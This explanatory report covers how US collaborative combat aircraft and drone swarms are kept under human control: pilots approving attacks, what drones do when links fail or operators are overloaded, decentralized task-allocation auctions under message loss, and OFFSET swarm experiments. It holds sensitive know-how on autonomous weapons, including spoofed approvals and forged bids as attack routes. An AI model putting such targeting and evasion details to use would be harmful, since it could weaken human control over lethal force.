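At a 2026 forum of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), Air Force officers described how pilots are meant to direct these aircraft. Aerospace America, the institute's magazine, reported that the drones respond to "intent-based commands", so the pilot states a goal and leaves the details to the software. That report and Anduril's description of its July missile test suggest roughly the following sequence, set in an invented situation.

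1. An F-22 pilot orders two wingmen to patrol an area and intercept aircraft approaching from the north.
2. The wingmen's software plans the patrol, including routes, altitudes and which aircraft searches where.
3. One wingman detects an aircraft with its own sensors or receives a track, a continuously updated estimate of the aircraft's position and movement, from somewhere else.
4. The software identifies it as a possible threat and recommends an attack.
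5. The pilot checks that the aircraft is hostile and authorizes the weapon.
6. The wingman moves into position and fires.

The wingmen must receive the first order and the approval in step 5, and they must send back the recommendation in step 4. They could do the rest without the pilot, though they would need a link to each other to divide the search, and perhaps another link to receive the track.

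The Air Force has tried the permission step in flight. Major Trent McMullen, an F-15 pilot and test officer at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, told the forum that the base uses two XQ-58 drones as stand-ins for CCA. The team began with basic navigation and safety checks, then moved on to one-against-one intercepts beyond visual range. The programs that choose the drone's tactics, which the team calls agents, ranged from hand-written rules to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Most recently, an F-15E and an F-16 flew with two XQ-58s in a two-against-two scenario.

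McMullen said the agents had to request permission before taking simulated shots, even when they had learned their tactics by trial and error. This is useful evidence because a neural network's tactics are hard to read in advance. Engineers can let the network choose how to maneuver and still put a separate barrier between its recommendation and the weapon. The barrier only has to check whether a valid approval has arrived.

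The team used the two-against-two event mainly to study the pilot's workload and awareness, and afterward made recommendations for displaying the autonomous aircraft's planned actions. McMullen did not say how long pilots took to answer requests, how many they refused or what the agents did when no answer came.

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger, from the command that trains and equips the Air Force's fighter units, told the same audience that Directive 3000.09 requires humans to stay in control of lethal decisions. The directive's wording is looser than that. In practice, Borger said, the software can identify threats and recommend attacks, while operators confirm that a target is hostile and authorize weapon release.

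### When nobody answers

A request can go unanswered even when the link works, because the pilot may be evading a missile, talking to another aircraft or reading a different alert. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said on December 1, 2026, that the mental load is "literally overwhelming" operators (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). He wanted the choice of what to shoot to become "largely intuitive" for the person making it.

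When a wingman receives no answer to a request, the request or the reply may have been lost, or the pilot may still be deciding. An automatic receipt from the fighter's radio would confirm that the request had arrived and that someone could still answer it. Delay matters in air combat because two aircraft flying toward each other at 300 meters per second each will close 9 kilometers in the 15 seconds a pilot might take to notice a request and respond.

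The Air Force's rule bars the wingman from treating silence as permission but leaves open what it may do instead, such as repeating the request, passing it to another authorized person, tracking the target from a safer distance, or leaving. Kendall's default covers a complete loss of communications but not a pilot who is too busy to reply.

The aircraft also has to check that an approval is genuine. Members of the AIAA panel acknowledged that an enemy might spoof communications by sending false messages that appear to come from a friendly source. The software must verify the sender just as strictly when an approval arrives after a minute's wait.

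A harder case is when the link fails between the approval and the shot. Suppose the pilot authorizes an attack on a particular aircraft, and the wingman needs 40 seconds to get into position. After 20 seconds the link drops. A person has selected this target, so Pentagon policy would allow the wingman to continue. But if the pilot learns at 30 seconds that the aircraft is friendly, the pilot cannot cancel the attack. The "pilot-defined parameters" in General White's statement could address this by giving each approval an expiry time and tying it to a single track. Having the approval lapse as soon as the link drops would be safer still, but an enemy could then stop an attack with a short burst of jamming. The Air Force has not said which of these approaches, if any, it has chosen.

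The return-to-base default also needs a time threshold. If the wingman turns back after 10 seconds without contact, a steep turn that puts its wing between the two antennas could end the mission. With a five-minute threshold, a wingman flying at 900 kilometers per hour would cover 75 kilometers without supervision before turning back. The software must also distinguish intentional silence from lost contact, or a wingman under emissions control would return to base.

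Suppliers advertise software that can do much more than fly the aircraft home. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, said its technology "enables mission execution, with no remote pilot, no communications, and no GPS", according to TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge*. The company's claim is about what its software can do, so it does not contradict Kendall's default, which was about what the Air Force would allow an armed aircraft to do. The Air Force could buy software that can finish a mission alone and still set it to turn back, or let it continue a reconnaissance flight but not an attack.

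### What the flights have tested

Most of the public flight tests have checked whether the aircraft carries out commands, which requires a working link. In February 2026, a YFQ-42A running Collins software followed commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours, partly to validate reliable data exchange, according to Military Times (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test* describes a test, announced by General Atomics in May, in which a pilot in an F-35 on the ground sent commands to an airborne MQ-20 Avenger. The test used a beyond-line-of-sight link, the kind that Kendall had not wanted to rely on for armed aircraft. The Avenger was a stand-in for a collaborative combat aircraft, and the test does not show that the Air Force has dropped Kendall's condition for attacks.

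The actual CCA prototypes began flying alongside crewed fighters in the summer. A YFQ-44A flew in formation with an F-35A in July, but the fighters did not control the drones on these flights. In September, Anduril was still working toward a true teaming demonstration (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). That demonstration came in early October, when an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to a single YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into maneuvers and simulated combat tasks in real time. The test is evidence that a fighter pilot can direct one wingman from the cockpit, but not that a pilot can direct several during a fight.

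Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that by November, Hivemind had flown CCA prototypes in formation and carried out tactics for air combat beyond visual range. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, mentioned in CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center*, tested air combat software on the X-62A, a modified F-16. A later DARPA program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, concerns fights between several aircraft beyond visual range. The X-62A carried safety pilots, so its flights are evidence of how well software can fight, but not of how an aircraft would perform out of contact.

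Anduril's missile test in July also depended on an operator's order. By the company's account, Lattice received a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to attack, and the aircraft fired "as instructed". This supports the Air Force's claim that a person gives the order. Anduril called the test a "beyond-line-of-sight strike" but did not make clear whether the phrase described the operator's link, the distance to the target or both. General Atomics also fired at a digital target in November, according to Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*.

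A large exercise would be a better test of how the aircraft copes with a crowded and unreliable network. In September, the Air Force planned to include CCA in Exercise Emerald Flag (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*), but no results appear to be public.

No public account of these flights appears to describe testers cutting the link to see what the aircraft would do. They may have done so without disclosing it. General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, declined to give Breaking Defense details of the July test, citing operational security. Every test drone must also have some procedure for losing contact. Checking that an aircraft follows orders before checking what it does without them is reasonable. But DARPA's CODE flights at Yuma in 2018 and 2019, which used small, slow drones, remain better public evidence of communications-denied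 operation than anything from the CCA program.

### Control from a cockpit or a command center

The person giving permission does not have to be in a fighter. *Cockpit or Command Center*, a CSIS paper by one of its researchers and three military officers, examines who should direct CCA in an imagined war against an equal opponent. It describes a trade-off between a nearby pilot, who can respond quickly to surprises, and commanders at a center, who see more of the war and can concentrate aircraft where they matter most. The paper's preferred choice depends on the mission. The last column of the table is an inference from where each controller would be.

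| Mission | Who directs the drones, in CSIS's view | Link it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping an area for enemy fighters | Pilot in a nearby fighter | Short and direct |
| Defending a large area against missiles | Radar aircraft or command center | Long, often through relays |
| Planned strikes on supply lines | Command center | Long, often by satellite |
| Hunting mobile ground forces | Pilot in a nearby fighter | Short and direct |
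| Supporting troops in combat | Controller on the ground with the troops | Short, but terrain may block it |

A standard approximation for the radio horizon explains why the cockpit fits Kendall's line-of-sight condition so well. The greatest direct distance between two antennas, in kilometers, is about

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in meters. Two aircraft at 10,000 meters can be about 820 kilometers apart before the Earth blocks the signal. A drone at that height can be only about 425 kilometers from a ground antenna 10 meters tall, and if it descends to 100 meters to hide from radar, the distance shrinks to about 54 kilometers. Jamming or a weak transmitter may reduce any of these figures, but a command center on another continent cannot have line of sight at all.

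Wingmen controlled by a nearby pilot can lose their operator without any jamming if the enemy shoots down the pilot's fighter. Another pilot or a command center could take over, but only if the wingmen are already set up to accept orders from the new controller and have a working link to it.

CSIS assumed that much of the network would survive. It wanted pilots to have high-bandwidth links with little delay, and its scenarios assumed that both sides could still use space and cyber capabilities to support their forces after a month of fighting. In one example, a command post learns that enemy fighters are about to attack a valuable support aircraft hundreds of miles away, so it takes the CCAs from a group of F-35s and sends them to help. This makes good use of the command post's wider view, but it moves the wingmen away from the pilots who could have controlled them directly. If the long-distance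 link failed on the way and the aircraft followed Kendall's default, they would turn back, leaving both the F-35s and the support aircraft without them.

CSIS also expected humans to remain "in the loop" on planned strikes by "encoding rules of engagement" when necessary. Borger, by contrast, described an operator who confirms each target and authorizes each weapon. After its link fails, an aircraft can still follow encoded rules but cannot get a new authorization.

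## How do drones divide up tasks when messages are lost?

Drones that have lost contact with their operator still have to decide which of them does what, a job called task allocation. If the enemy shoots one down, the others have to divide up its work. They do this over the short-range radio links between them, which may also drop messages.

A central planner, on the ground or on a lead drone, needs a working two-way link to every drone. If a drone cannot report, the planner has to estimate where it is and what it has finished. A drone that cannot receive new orders keeps following its old ones and may fly to a site that the planner has since assigned to another drone.

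Decentralized allocation puts the planning software on every drone. Each drone plans from its own data and whatever messages reach it, so the group can survive the loss of any one member. But drones with different data can make different plans.

### An auction without an auctioneer

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, described a method that *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) still calls a cornerstone of the field. In its simpler form, each drone takes one task at a time and repeats four steps:

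1. Bid. The drone scores every task, for example giving nearer sites higher scores. It bids on its best-scoring task, leaving out any for which it already knows of a higher bid.
2. Share. It sends its neighbors a list of the highest bid it knows of for each task, and who made it.
3. Accept the highest bid. When a neighbor's list arrives, it replaces any lower bids in its own.
4. Release. If another drone has outbid it, it gives up the task and bids on something else.

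Drones pass high bids from neighbor to neighbor until all their lists agree. They compare only bids, so they can settle a conflict even if they disagree about where things are.

Suppose three drones have to visit three sites, with these invented scores:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| Drone B | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Drone C | 55 | 75 | 45 |

A and B both bid on site 1 first, while C bids on site 2. If every message arrives, B learns that A has bid 90 for site 1, so B releases that site. B cannot win site 2 either, because C's bid of 75 beats B's 60, so B takes site 3. The drones visit all three sites for a total score of 215, the highest possible with these numbers.

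Now suppose A's message to B gets lost and the drones then fly out of radio range. B's list still shows its own 80 as the highest bid for site 1, so B keeps the site. A has received B's bid, but A's own is higher, so A keeps the site too. A and B both fly to site 1, C flies to site 2, and no drone goes to site 3.

One more exchange would have fixed this, because C had received A's bid and would have passed it to B, which would then have switched to site 3. In this kind of auction, a lost message causes a lasting problem mainly when no later message replaces it, for example when contact ends soon afterward.

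Some messages also matter more than others. *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games* (Collins, Hill and Brown, 2026), funded by US Air Force and Army research offices, identifies the fewest links a group needs to perform as well as it would with full communication. A drone needs to hear from another only if the other has taken a task the first could do and would prefer to its own. The model gives each task the same value for every drone, but the reasoning carries over to the example. B would prefer site 1 or site 2 to site 3, so it needs to hear from A and C. A and C already have their favorite sites, so they don't need to hear from anyone. Only two of the six one-way links matter, and the lost message was on one of them.

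An enemy could exploit the auction without jamming it. If a forged message contained an impossibly high bid for site 1, every drone that accepted it would release the site. The drones therefore have to verify who sent each bid.

### Bundles and their guarantee

A drone that can visit several sites should plan its route through them together. In the second version that Choi and colleagues described, the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), each drone builds an ordered list of tasks and bids on each one according to how much it would add:

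bid = the highest value, over all positions n, of [ S(route with the task inserted at position n) − S(current route) ]

S is the total score of a route. If a drone's route scores 100, and adding a site at the best point in the route would raise the score to 130, the drone bids 30 for that site. When a single message tells the drone that it has been outbid on a task, it can lose several assignments, because it releases that task and every task it added afterward, having calculated those later bids on the assumption that it would do the lost task.

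Choi and colleagues proved that the bidding ends without conflicts under certain conditions, and that the total score cannot fall below a fixed fraction of the best possible score. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (Sao, Ho and colleagues, 2025) gives that fraction as 50 percent.

An auction can come close to that limit with only two drones and two sites. Drone A scores 10 for site 1 and 9.9 for site 2. Drone B scores 9.9 for site 1 and 0 for site 2, which it cannot reach. A wins site 1, B gets nothing useful, and the total is 10. If A had taken site 2 and B had taken site 1, the total would have been 19.8.

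The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The value of adding a task must not rise as the drone takes on more tasks. A score based only on extra travel can break this rule, because a site next door to one already on the route costs little to add.
- The network must be connected, so that messages can reach every drone, directly or through others. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, note that the links may change during the negotiation if, taken together over a limited period, they still connect the whole group.
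- In the original version, the drones must bid and share in synchronized rounds.
- For the 50 percent limit, the drones must also have accurate data about the situation.

If the network is connected, does not change and loses no messages, the drones agree within N × D rounds, where N is the number of tasks the group can take on and D is the largest number of hops a message needs to get from one drone to another. For example, four drones in a chain are at most three hops apart. With ten tasks and room for three per drone, they can take on all ten and need at most 10 × 3 = 30 rounds to agree.

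Synchronized rounds are hard to enforce when drones are scattered, so *Decentralized task allocation for dynamic environments* (2012), an MIT thesis, introduced ACBBA, an asynchronous version in which each drone works at its own pace.

The guarantee weakens when drones decide without knowing what others have chosen. Grimsman, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization*, studied a related method in which agents choose one after another. They found that performance falls roughly in proportion to the size of the largest group that decides independently. When agents can share only limited information, the best design splits them into equal teams whose members know all earlier choices within their team.

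Sao and colleagues modified CBBA so that a drone broadcasts only when its bids or list of winners has changed, instead of in every round. In simulations with 5 to 50 drones, this cut broadcasts by up to 52 percent without increasing travel. Fewer broadcasts would help a group under emissions control, but the study assumed a connected network and left packet loss to future work. The modified version drops the repeated broadcasts that make up for lost messages in standard CBBA. A drone that hears nothing from a neighbor also cannot tell whether the neighbor has nothing new to report or its message was lost.

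### Six methods on a failing network

Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, published in September, tested what happens when messages do get lost. They simulated four robots visiting ten targets on a grid of 19 by 19 cells. They ran six methods on the same 500 target layouts, under 25 communication conditions:

- Single-task auction (CBAA): the four-step auction described above.
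- Bundle auction (ACBBA): the asynchronous version of CBBA.
- Performance impact (PI): each robot compares how much a target adds to its own route with how much it adds to another robot's, and the robot with the smaller addition keeps it.
- Hybrid planning (HIPC): each robot predicts what its teammates will do, plans for the whole team, keeps its own part and then uses messages to correct conflicts.
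- Matching (DMCHBA): each robot works out the whole team's assignment from the information it has, using the same fixed procedure, and sends no bids.
- Genetic search (DGA): each robot generates many plans for the whole team, combines and alters the best ones, and shares improvements.

One of the 25 conditions had no message loss. The others used three models of loss, with eight levels of severity each. In the first model, every message had the same independent chance of being lost, from 5 to 70 percent depending on the severity level.

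In the second, the Gilbert–Elliott model, each link switches between a good state and a bad one, so losses come in bursts. Bursts make repeating a message much less useful. If a quarter of messages are lost independently, the chance of losing three in a row is 0.25³, or about 1.6 percent. In one burst setting that Lott and Honary used, a quarter of messages are also lost, but a link that has just failed has an 85 percent chance of failing again. The chance of losing three in a row is then 0.25 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 18 percent.

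In the third model, Rayleigh fading, loss depends on distance and random changes in signal strength. At the fifth of the eight levels, the formula gives a message a 95 percent chance of arriving when the robots are 6 meters apart, but only 23 percent at 18 meters. Nearby robots can therefore stay coordinated while those at opposite ends of the group lose contact.

The first three columns of figures in this table are averages over the 24 conditions with losses. The last two come from a separate test in which the robots stayed still and negotiated for up to 500 rounds while half their messages were lost. Lott and Honary counted a plan as complete if it gave every target to exactly one robot, and as stable if it then stopped changing.

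| Method | Longest route of any robot (steps) | Total travel (steps) | Messages per step | Complete plans, out of 100 | Stable plans, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task auction | 26.0 | 96.4 | 5.2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Bundle auction | 26.9 | 95.7 | 3.7 | 35 | 9 |
| Performance impact | 29.1 | 105.9 | 2.5 | 18 | 3 |
| Hybrid planning | 25.1 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Matching | 24.8 | 90.0 | 2.1 | 100 | 100 |
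| Genetic search | 24.5 | 67.2 | 3.4 | 5 | 4 |

The methods differed little in their longest route, which indicates how soon the group finishes. They differed much more in total travel, partly because some made more duplicate visits. When Lott and Honary set the methods to minimize total travel, genetic search averaged 1.2 duplicate visits per mission, hybrid planning 1.3 and performance impact 3.4. The performance impact method was also the most sensitive to message loss, since its total travel was only 62.5 steps when every message arrived.

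Matching kept its perfect record in the stationary test because it did not depend on messages there. All the robots started with the same map and positions, so they all calculated the same answer. Matching needs few messages, but it depends on the robots having the same data. An auction can cope with different data as long as messages get through. In a real fight, drones that have been apart for ten minutes are likely to have different data about which drones are still flying and which tasks are finished.

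In the moving missions, genetic search kept the longest route travelled by any robot shorter than the other methods did. In the stationary test, robots using it almost always failed to agree on a plan when half of messages were lost, because it sent plans in fragments and a robot could use a plan only if every fragment arrived. Robots in the moving missions could start with an imperfect plan and correct it on the way. That works well for visiting places, where a mistake means some extra travel. With perfect communication, genetic search also took 9.6 seconds of laptop computing time per mission, compared with 0.025 seconds for matching.

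The benchmark is good evidence about how the six methods compare in a simple setting, because all were tested with the same layouts, movement rules and radio conditions. It is weaker evidence about combat drones, because the grid had no obstacles, the robots were identical, and the messages they used to avoid collisions were never lost. Each mission also continued until the robots had visited every target, so overlooking a target at first only delayed the mission. Drones with limited fuel might not be able to go back for a target they had overlooked.

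### Planning less far ahead

In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026), a companion study, Lott and Honary tested how many future targets each robot should claim. When no messages were lost, all three methods they tested had the lowest total travel with a limit of 12 targets per robot, which was effectively no limit. When a quarter of messages were lost, the best limit for the bundle auction and performance impact methods fell to two. Keeping the limit at 12 raised their total travel by 14 and 7 percent respectively, and made the longest route 30 and 42 percent longer. Hybrid planning, the third method, still did well when robots could claim many targets.

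This is probably because a robot that claims more tasks has more claims that can go out of date. If it claims eight targets and then changes its route, several messages have to get through before its teammates' lists are right again. The result also matters for testing, because settings tuned over a perfect network may be the wrong ones for a poor network.

Liu and Zhang simulated a much more scattered group of drones, which deliver medicine and food over an area 10 kilometers on each side but have radios that reach only 250 meters. A mission with ten drones and 30 tasks includes about 15 meetings between pairs of drones, typically lasting 12 seconds each.

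The CC-OPI method lets drones renegotiate their tasks in flight whenever they meet, finish a task or near a deadline. Each drone favors tasks near its starting position, which makes it less likely to pick the same task as a distant drone it cannot contact. When two drones meet, they merge their lists of finished tasks. A drone within 50 meters of its task keeps it even if another drone makes a better bid, so that late messages do not divert it.

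CC-OPI completed about 80 percent of the tasks that the drones could have reached in time. With older methods, drones negotiated once at the start over the same short-range radios, then kept to the plan, and completed 58 to 62 percent. But they had almost no other drones in range when they negotiated. When Liu and Zhang tested the older methods with a full network, the drones completed 80 to 93 percent. If planners know all the tasks before takeoff, dividing them up while the links still work may do at least as well as renegotiating in flight. Renegotiation should be more useful when something changes, such as a new task or a lost drone. Liu and Zhang tested new tasks but not lost drones.

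They also point out that if two groups never regain contact, no method can resolve a conflict between them.

### When the task is an attack

In all these studies of message loss, the drones have an agreed list of tasks, and a duplicate visit counts as wasted effort. In the Lott and Honary benchmark, the second robot to reach a task has traveled for nothing. In CC-OPI, a drone that finds a task already done moves on to another.

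An attack cannot be undone. A second missile fired at the same target may be wasted, which matters if the group has only six, and it may kill people who came to help after the first strike. A missed target can be just as serious if it is an air defense missile that then shoots down a crewed aircraft.

Suppose drone A is assigned to attack a launcher, and drone B then stops hearing from A. A may have destroyed the launcher, but its report didn't get through. A may have fired and missed, or been shot down on the way, or it may still be waiting for a clear view. B can't tell which of these happened, but they call for different actions.

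Asking A to confirm does not fully solve the problem, because the confirmation can get lost too. The designer has to choose which error to risk. If only A may attack the launcher, the group will not attack it twice, but the launcher survives if A is shot down first. If B may take over after ten minutes of silence, the launcher is more likely to be destroyed, but B may repeat an attack A has already made. No rule can guarantee exactly one attack when any message can get lost and any drone can be shot down.

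B could look before firing, as the drones in CC-OPI do when they arrive. But it is harder to see whether a launcher still works than whether a box of medicine has been delivered. A damaged launcher may look intact, and smoke may hide an intact one.

Some techniques that help with visits also need changing for attacks. CC-OPI's rule that a drone keeps its task during the last 50 meters prevents pointless switching. On an armed drone, a human recall or news that the target is already destroyed should override such a rule until the weapon is released.

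A commander could also use different rules for different targets. Letting a second drone take over may be reasonable for a radar on an empty hill. For a vehicle near houses, it may be better to let the target survive than to risk attacking it twice.

### Dividing targets and choosing them

Task allocation assigns drones to targets already on a list, which is a separate step from choosing the targets. An auction works the same way whether a person approved every entry or the drones' own sensors added them, so evidence that drones can divide up tasks doesn't show that they can choose targets well. For example, CODE's aircraft could divide up a search among themselves, but that doesn't establish who should approve what they find.

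If an operator approves three launchers and then loses contact, the drones can reassign those launchers among themselves without attacking anything the operator did not choose. Under Directive 3000.09, they are still semi-autonomous weapons, as they would be if they divided up the vehicles in a convoy the operator had selected. If the drones find a fourth launcher after losing contact and attack it, they have selected a target themselves.

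This distinction is clear in principle, but allocation can still affect what gets attacked. If the group has weapons for only two of the three approved launchers, its scoring formula determines which two it attacks. The operator approved an attack on any of them, but may not have known which the software would prioritize.

Allocation can also change the attack that a person approved. Suppose an operator approves a strike by drone A, which carries a small warhead, after checking that a nearby house is outside the area the warhead would damage. The enemy shoots A down, and the auction passes the target to drone B, whose warhead is twice as large. The estimate of harm to civilians no longer applies. An approval should therefore state which weapons it covers, and the software should prevent drones with other weapons from bidding on the target. Any expiry time on the approval should still apply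 when the target passes to another drone.

Software can keep the list of targets separate from the auction that assigns them. In *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), Lott and Honary added a gate that holds new tasks and releases them in batches to the software that divides up the work. They did this to save computing time, and they assumed that every message arrived. A robot that passed over a task's location before the gate released the task could not complete it.

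An armed drone group could use such a gate to require human approval. The drones would report a new launcher and keep it out of the auction until a person approved it. Meanwhile, they could still reassign work on approved targets. Waiting for approval would delay the response to new targets. In Lott and Honary's simulations, when new tasks arrived about every 13 seconds, holding them for release in groups of four added 20 to 24 seconds to the average time before a robot reached one. If the operator is out of contact, the new launcher could stay out of the auction for the rest of the mission.

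The gate would control only what enters the list. A drone could still misidentify another vehicle as an approved launcher, and an auction would pass that error on to whichever drone won the task.

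## What have US swarm programs asked for?

Requiring a person to approve every new target works only if the radio link holds and the person has time to look at each one. The link is usually the main obstacle with three drones, but with 200 an operator could fall behind even over a perfect link. US swarm programs have had to deal with both limits, though officials often describe the software they want without saying which one it is meant to overcome.

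Two early demonstrations focused mostly on getting drones to fly together. In 2015 the Office of Naval Research flew nine small drones in formation under its LOCUST program (Low-Cost UAV Swarming Technology). It said a person would always monitor the mission and be able to take over, which requires a working link. In October 2016, three Navy fighters released 103 Perdix microdrones over China Lake in California. The drones had no leader and shared information with one another, so the group could carry on when individual drones dropped out. Neither demonstration included an attack, so they are evidence only of coordination.

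### OFFSET: a large swarm with its commander nearby

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) program started in 2017 and held its final field experiment in November 2021. It aimed to give small infantry units large teams of air and ground robots for missions in cities (DARPA, *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment*, 2021). Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each built a complete swarm system. The goal was to launch 250 robots from a small area (Brown and Adams, *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, 2023).

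OFFSET's requirements emphasized the swarm's size far more than its independence from the operator. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) lists the requirements that guided Northrop's design. The system had to support 250 networked robots, let one operator control more than 150, and provide robust communications in a real, uncertain environment. The list doesn't specify how long the swarm must work without its operator. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports that Raytheon's team assumed the commander would be near the battle with "reliable, low latency data links". CODE's developers, by contrast, had to assume a very slow link that might fail.

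The final experiment took place in a mock town at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky–Tennessee border. Janes had reported beforehand that each company would try to put more than 200 drones under one operator, but neither reached that number. The last row of the table gives the companies' own figures, from C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*.

| | Raytheon BBN | Northrop Grumman |
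|---|---|---|
| Physical robots in the fleet | 183 | 274 |
| Air and ground robots | 139 air, 44 ground | 177 air, 97 ground |
| Robots under one operator | 130, plus 30 simulated | 174 |

A swarm's size can mean the number of robots ready to deploy or the number moving. On November 16, Raytheon's team set out 91 physical robots and tried to launch them all at once in front of visitors, but only 74 deployed in the first 35 minutes. Many of the drones had to return for a new battery after 10 to 20 minutes. Taranta and colleagues attribute the failure to reach 250 robots to logistics rather than technology.

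The robots attacked only in simulation. The Navy laboratory that ran the exercise placed 1,901 machine-readable tags around the town to represent civilians, hostile fighters, bombs and other objects. A robot could "neutralize" some of them by Bluetooth. In Raytheon's system, a robot that read a tag looked up what it represented, which triggered any required response. Adams and colleagues describe a commander who chose areas and tactics and decided when each phase of the plan should begin, but they do not describe the commander approving attacks on individual hostiles. Northrop's design similarly let a robot interrupt its journey to engage a threat it recognized as inescapable.

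In both systems, a person started the operation and software could handle individual encounters. A real weapon that chose its targets this way would count as autonomous under Directive 3000.09, but research programs like OFFSET do not need the directive's senior review. The tags made identification much easier than in a war, because a robot that got close enough could read from them whether a "person" was hostile, friendly or harmless. The experiment so offers almost no evidence about whether such robots could tell a fighter from a civilian.

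### Links that failed without a jammer

The published accounts of OFFSET describe many communications failures but no jamming. Raytheon's robots used LTE, the technology behind 4G phones, and lost contact whenever a building or tree blocked their line of sight to a base station. Every message went through the base station, so a robot that lost contact with it could not warn another robot right beside it.

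On November 17, the network needed repeated restarts during the first hour and a half, and each one required restarting every robot. Later in the shift, drones of one of the older types began falling out of the sky in the strongest gusts the team had ever flown in. The commander could not recall the others of that type until the control display started receiving their positions again.

Northrop's team began with ordinary Wi-Fi and found large dead zones among the concrete buildings. It switched to a mesh network, in which each robot relays messages for the others, so the robots no longer depended on any one access point. But with more than a few tens of robots, the standard messaging software lost so much data that the network became almost unusable, and the team had to write its own. Short links between drones are hard to jam, but they can still fail if too many drones transmit at once.

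Even with a mesh, the operator's software collected bids from the robots and assigned tasks centrally, partly to save network traffic. A robot that could not reach the software therefore received no new tasks. In an earlier experiment at Fort Benning, Georgia, the company Heron Systems replaced this arrangement with a decentralized auction of the general kind that Choi and colleagues developed. Robots could then take on tasks without a direct connection to the operator, as long as they could reach other robots.

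Northrop also gave its operator a separate emergency channel that would make every drone land immediately, but it used the same 2.4 gigahertz band as the mesh network. A jammer covering that band might block both the operator's orders and the emergency landing command. A safety crew can deal with that on a research range, but an armed swarm would need its permission to attack to expire automatically.

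Once they had a task, OFFSET's robots could do a fair amount without contact. They planned their own routes, and Raytheon's drones flew back automatically when they finished or ran low on power. The robots usually needed the network to coordinate with one another, and the published requirements did not include attacking while cut off.

### How busy was the commander?

Adams and colleagues, who had helped build Raytheon's system, measured its commanders' workload. Over 12 shifts, two commanders wore sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. Software combined the readings into a workload score from 0 to 100, usually every five seconds, and counted 60 or more as overload. Of the 12,181 usable scores, 377, or about 3 percent, were in the overload range.

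The overloads came in clusters. During the visitors' demonstration on November 16, 70 of the 432 scores in the first 35 minutes were overloads, or 16 percent. The commander was launching robots, trying to free ones that had blocked each other, and working out which had finished their tasks and which were out of action. The longest continuous overload, at four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the commander had only about 30 simulated robots to manage but the team was struggling with the LTE network. A poor link can therefore also take up the operator's attention, even with few robots to supervise.

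The study's answer to the question in its title is an emphatic yes. That is fair for trained people giving broad orders, but several things limit how far it applies to an ordinary soldier:

- Both commanders were developers of the system and had been on the project for four years.
- The virtual reality headset left no room for an eye tracker. The researchers filled in the visual part of the workload, which they expected to be a major one, with an average from a model of a different task.
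- The overload threshold came from earlier work on different supervision tasks, including one with a single simulated aircraft.
- High stress seems to have raised the estimates of physical effort, so some of the overloads may not have been real.

The commanders also avoided most decisions about individual robots. Julie Adams told Oregon State University that one person cannot drive that many vehicles, so the commander picks a play, as a quarterback does, and makes small adjustments. One commander reported feeling "red lined" during a shift that did require individual decisions. The software could not be trusted to keep real and simulated drones apart, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake might endanger the safety crew. Approving attacks one by one, which the study did not test, would also involve a long series of individual choices with serious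 consequences for getting one wrong.

"One operator" can mean a team. At Northrop's station, a swarm commander chose the plan, an operator entered it, and an engineer monitored the network and the robots. A fourth person managed field operations with eight or nine helpers. Taranta and colleagues write that they based these roles on how much they found one person could handle.

### A limit set by jamming and a limit set by attention

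A simple formula, which Taranta and colleagues take from earlier research on robot control, estimates how many similar robots one person can operate:

number of robots = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it. If a drone can search for 300 seconds before it finds something that needs a decision, and an operator takes 20 seconds to decide, one operator can handle (300 + 20) / 20 = 16 drones. For one operator to handle 160 drones at 20 seconds per decision, each drone could need a decision only about once every 53 minutes. Earlier experiments, in which people gave robots more individual attention, found a practical limit of 8 to 12 robots.

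Northrop said its OFFSET swarm detected about 600 tags in roughly 20 minutes, or one every two seconds. No one could examine each tag properly at that speed. If only one in 20 was a possible target, a person would have a much more reasonable 40 seconds for each, but software would have to filter out the other 570 detections without that person seeing them.

Jamming and a shortage of attention can both leave a drone waiting for an answer, but they call for different remedies.

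| Remedy | When the link is jammed | When the operator is too busy |
|---|---|---|
| A better radio | Helps | Does not help |
| More operators | Does not help | Helps |
| Software that reports only likely targets | Helps on a weak link, but not a dead one | Helps |
| Approving several chosen targets together | Helps if done before the link fails | Helps |
| Permission to attack any target of a given type | Removes the need to ask | Removes the need to ask |

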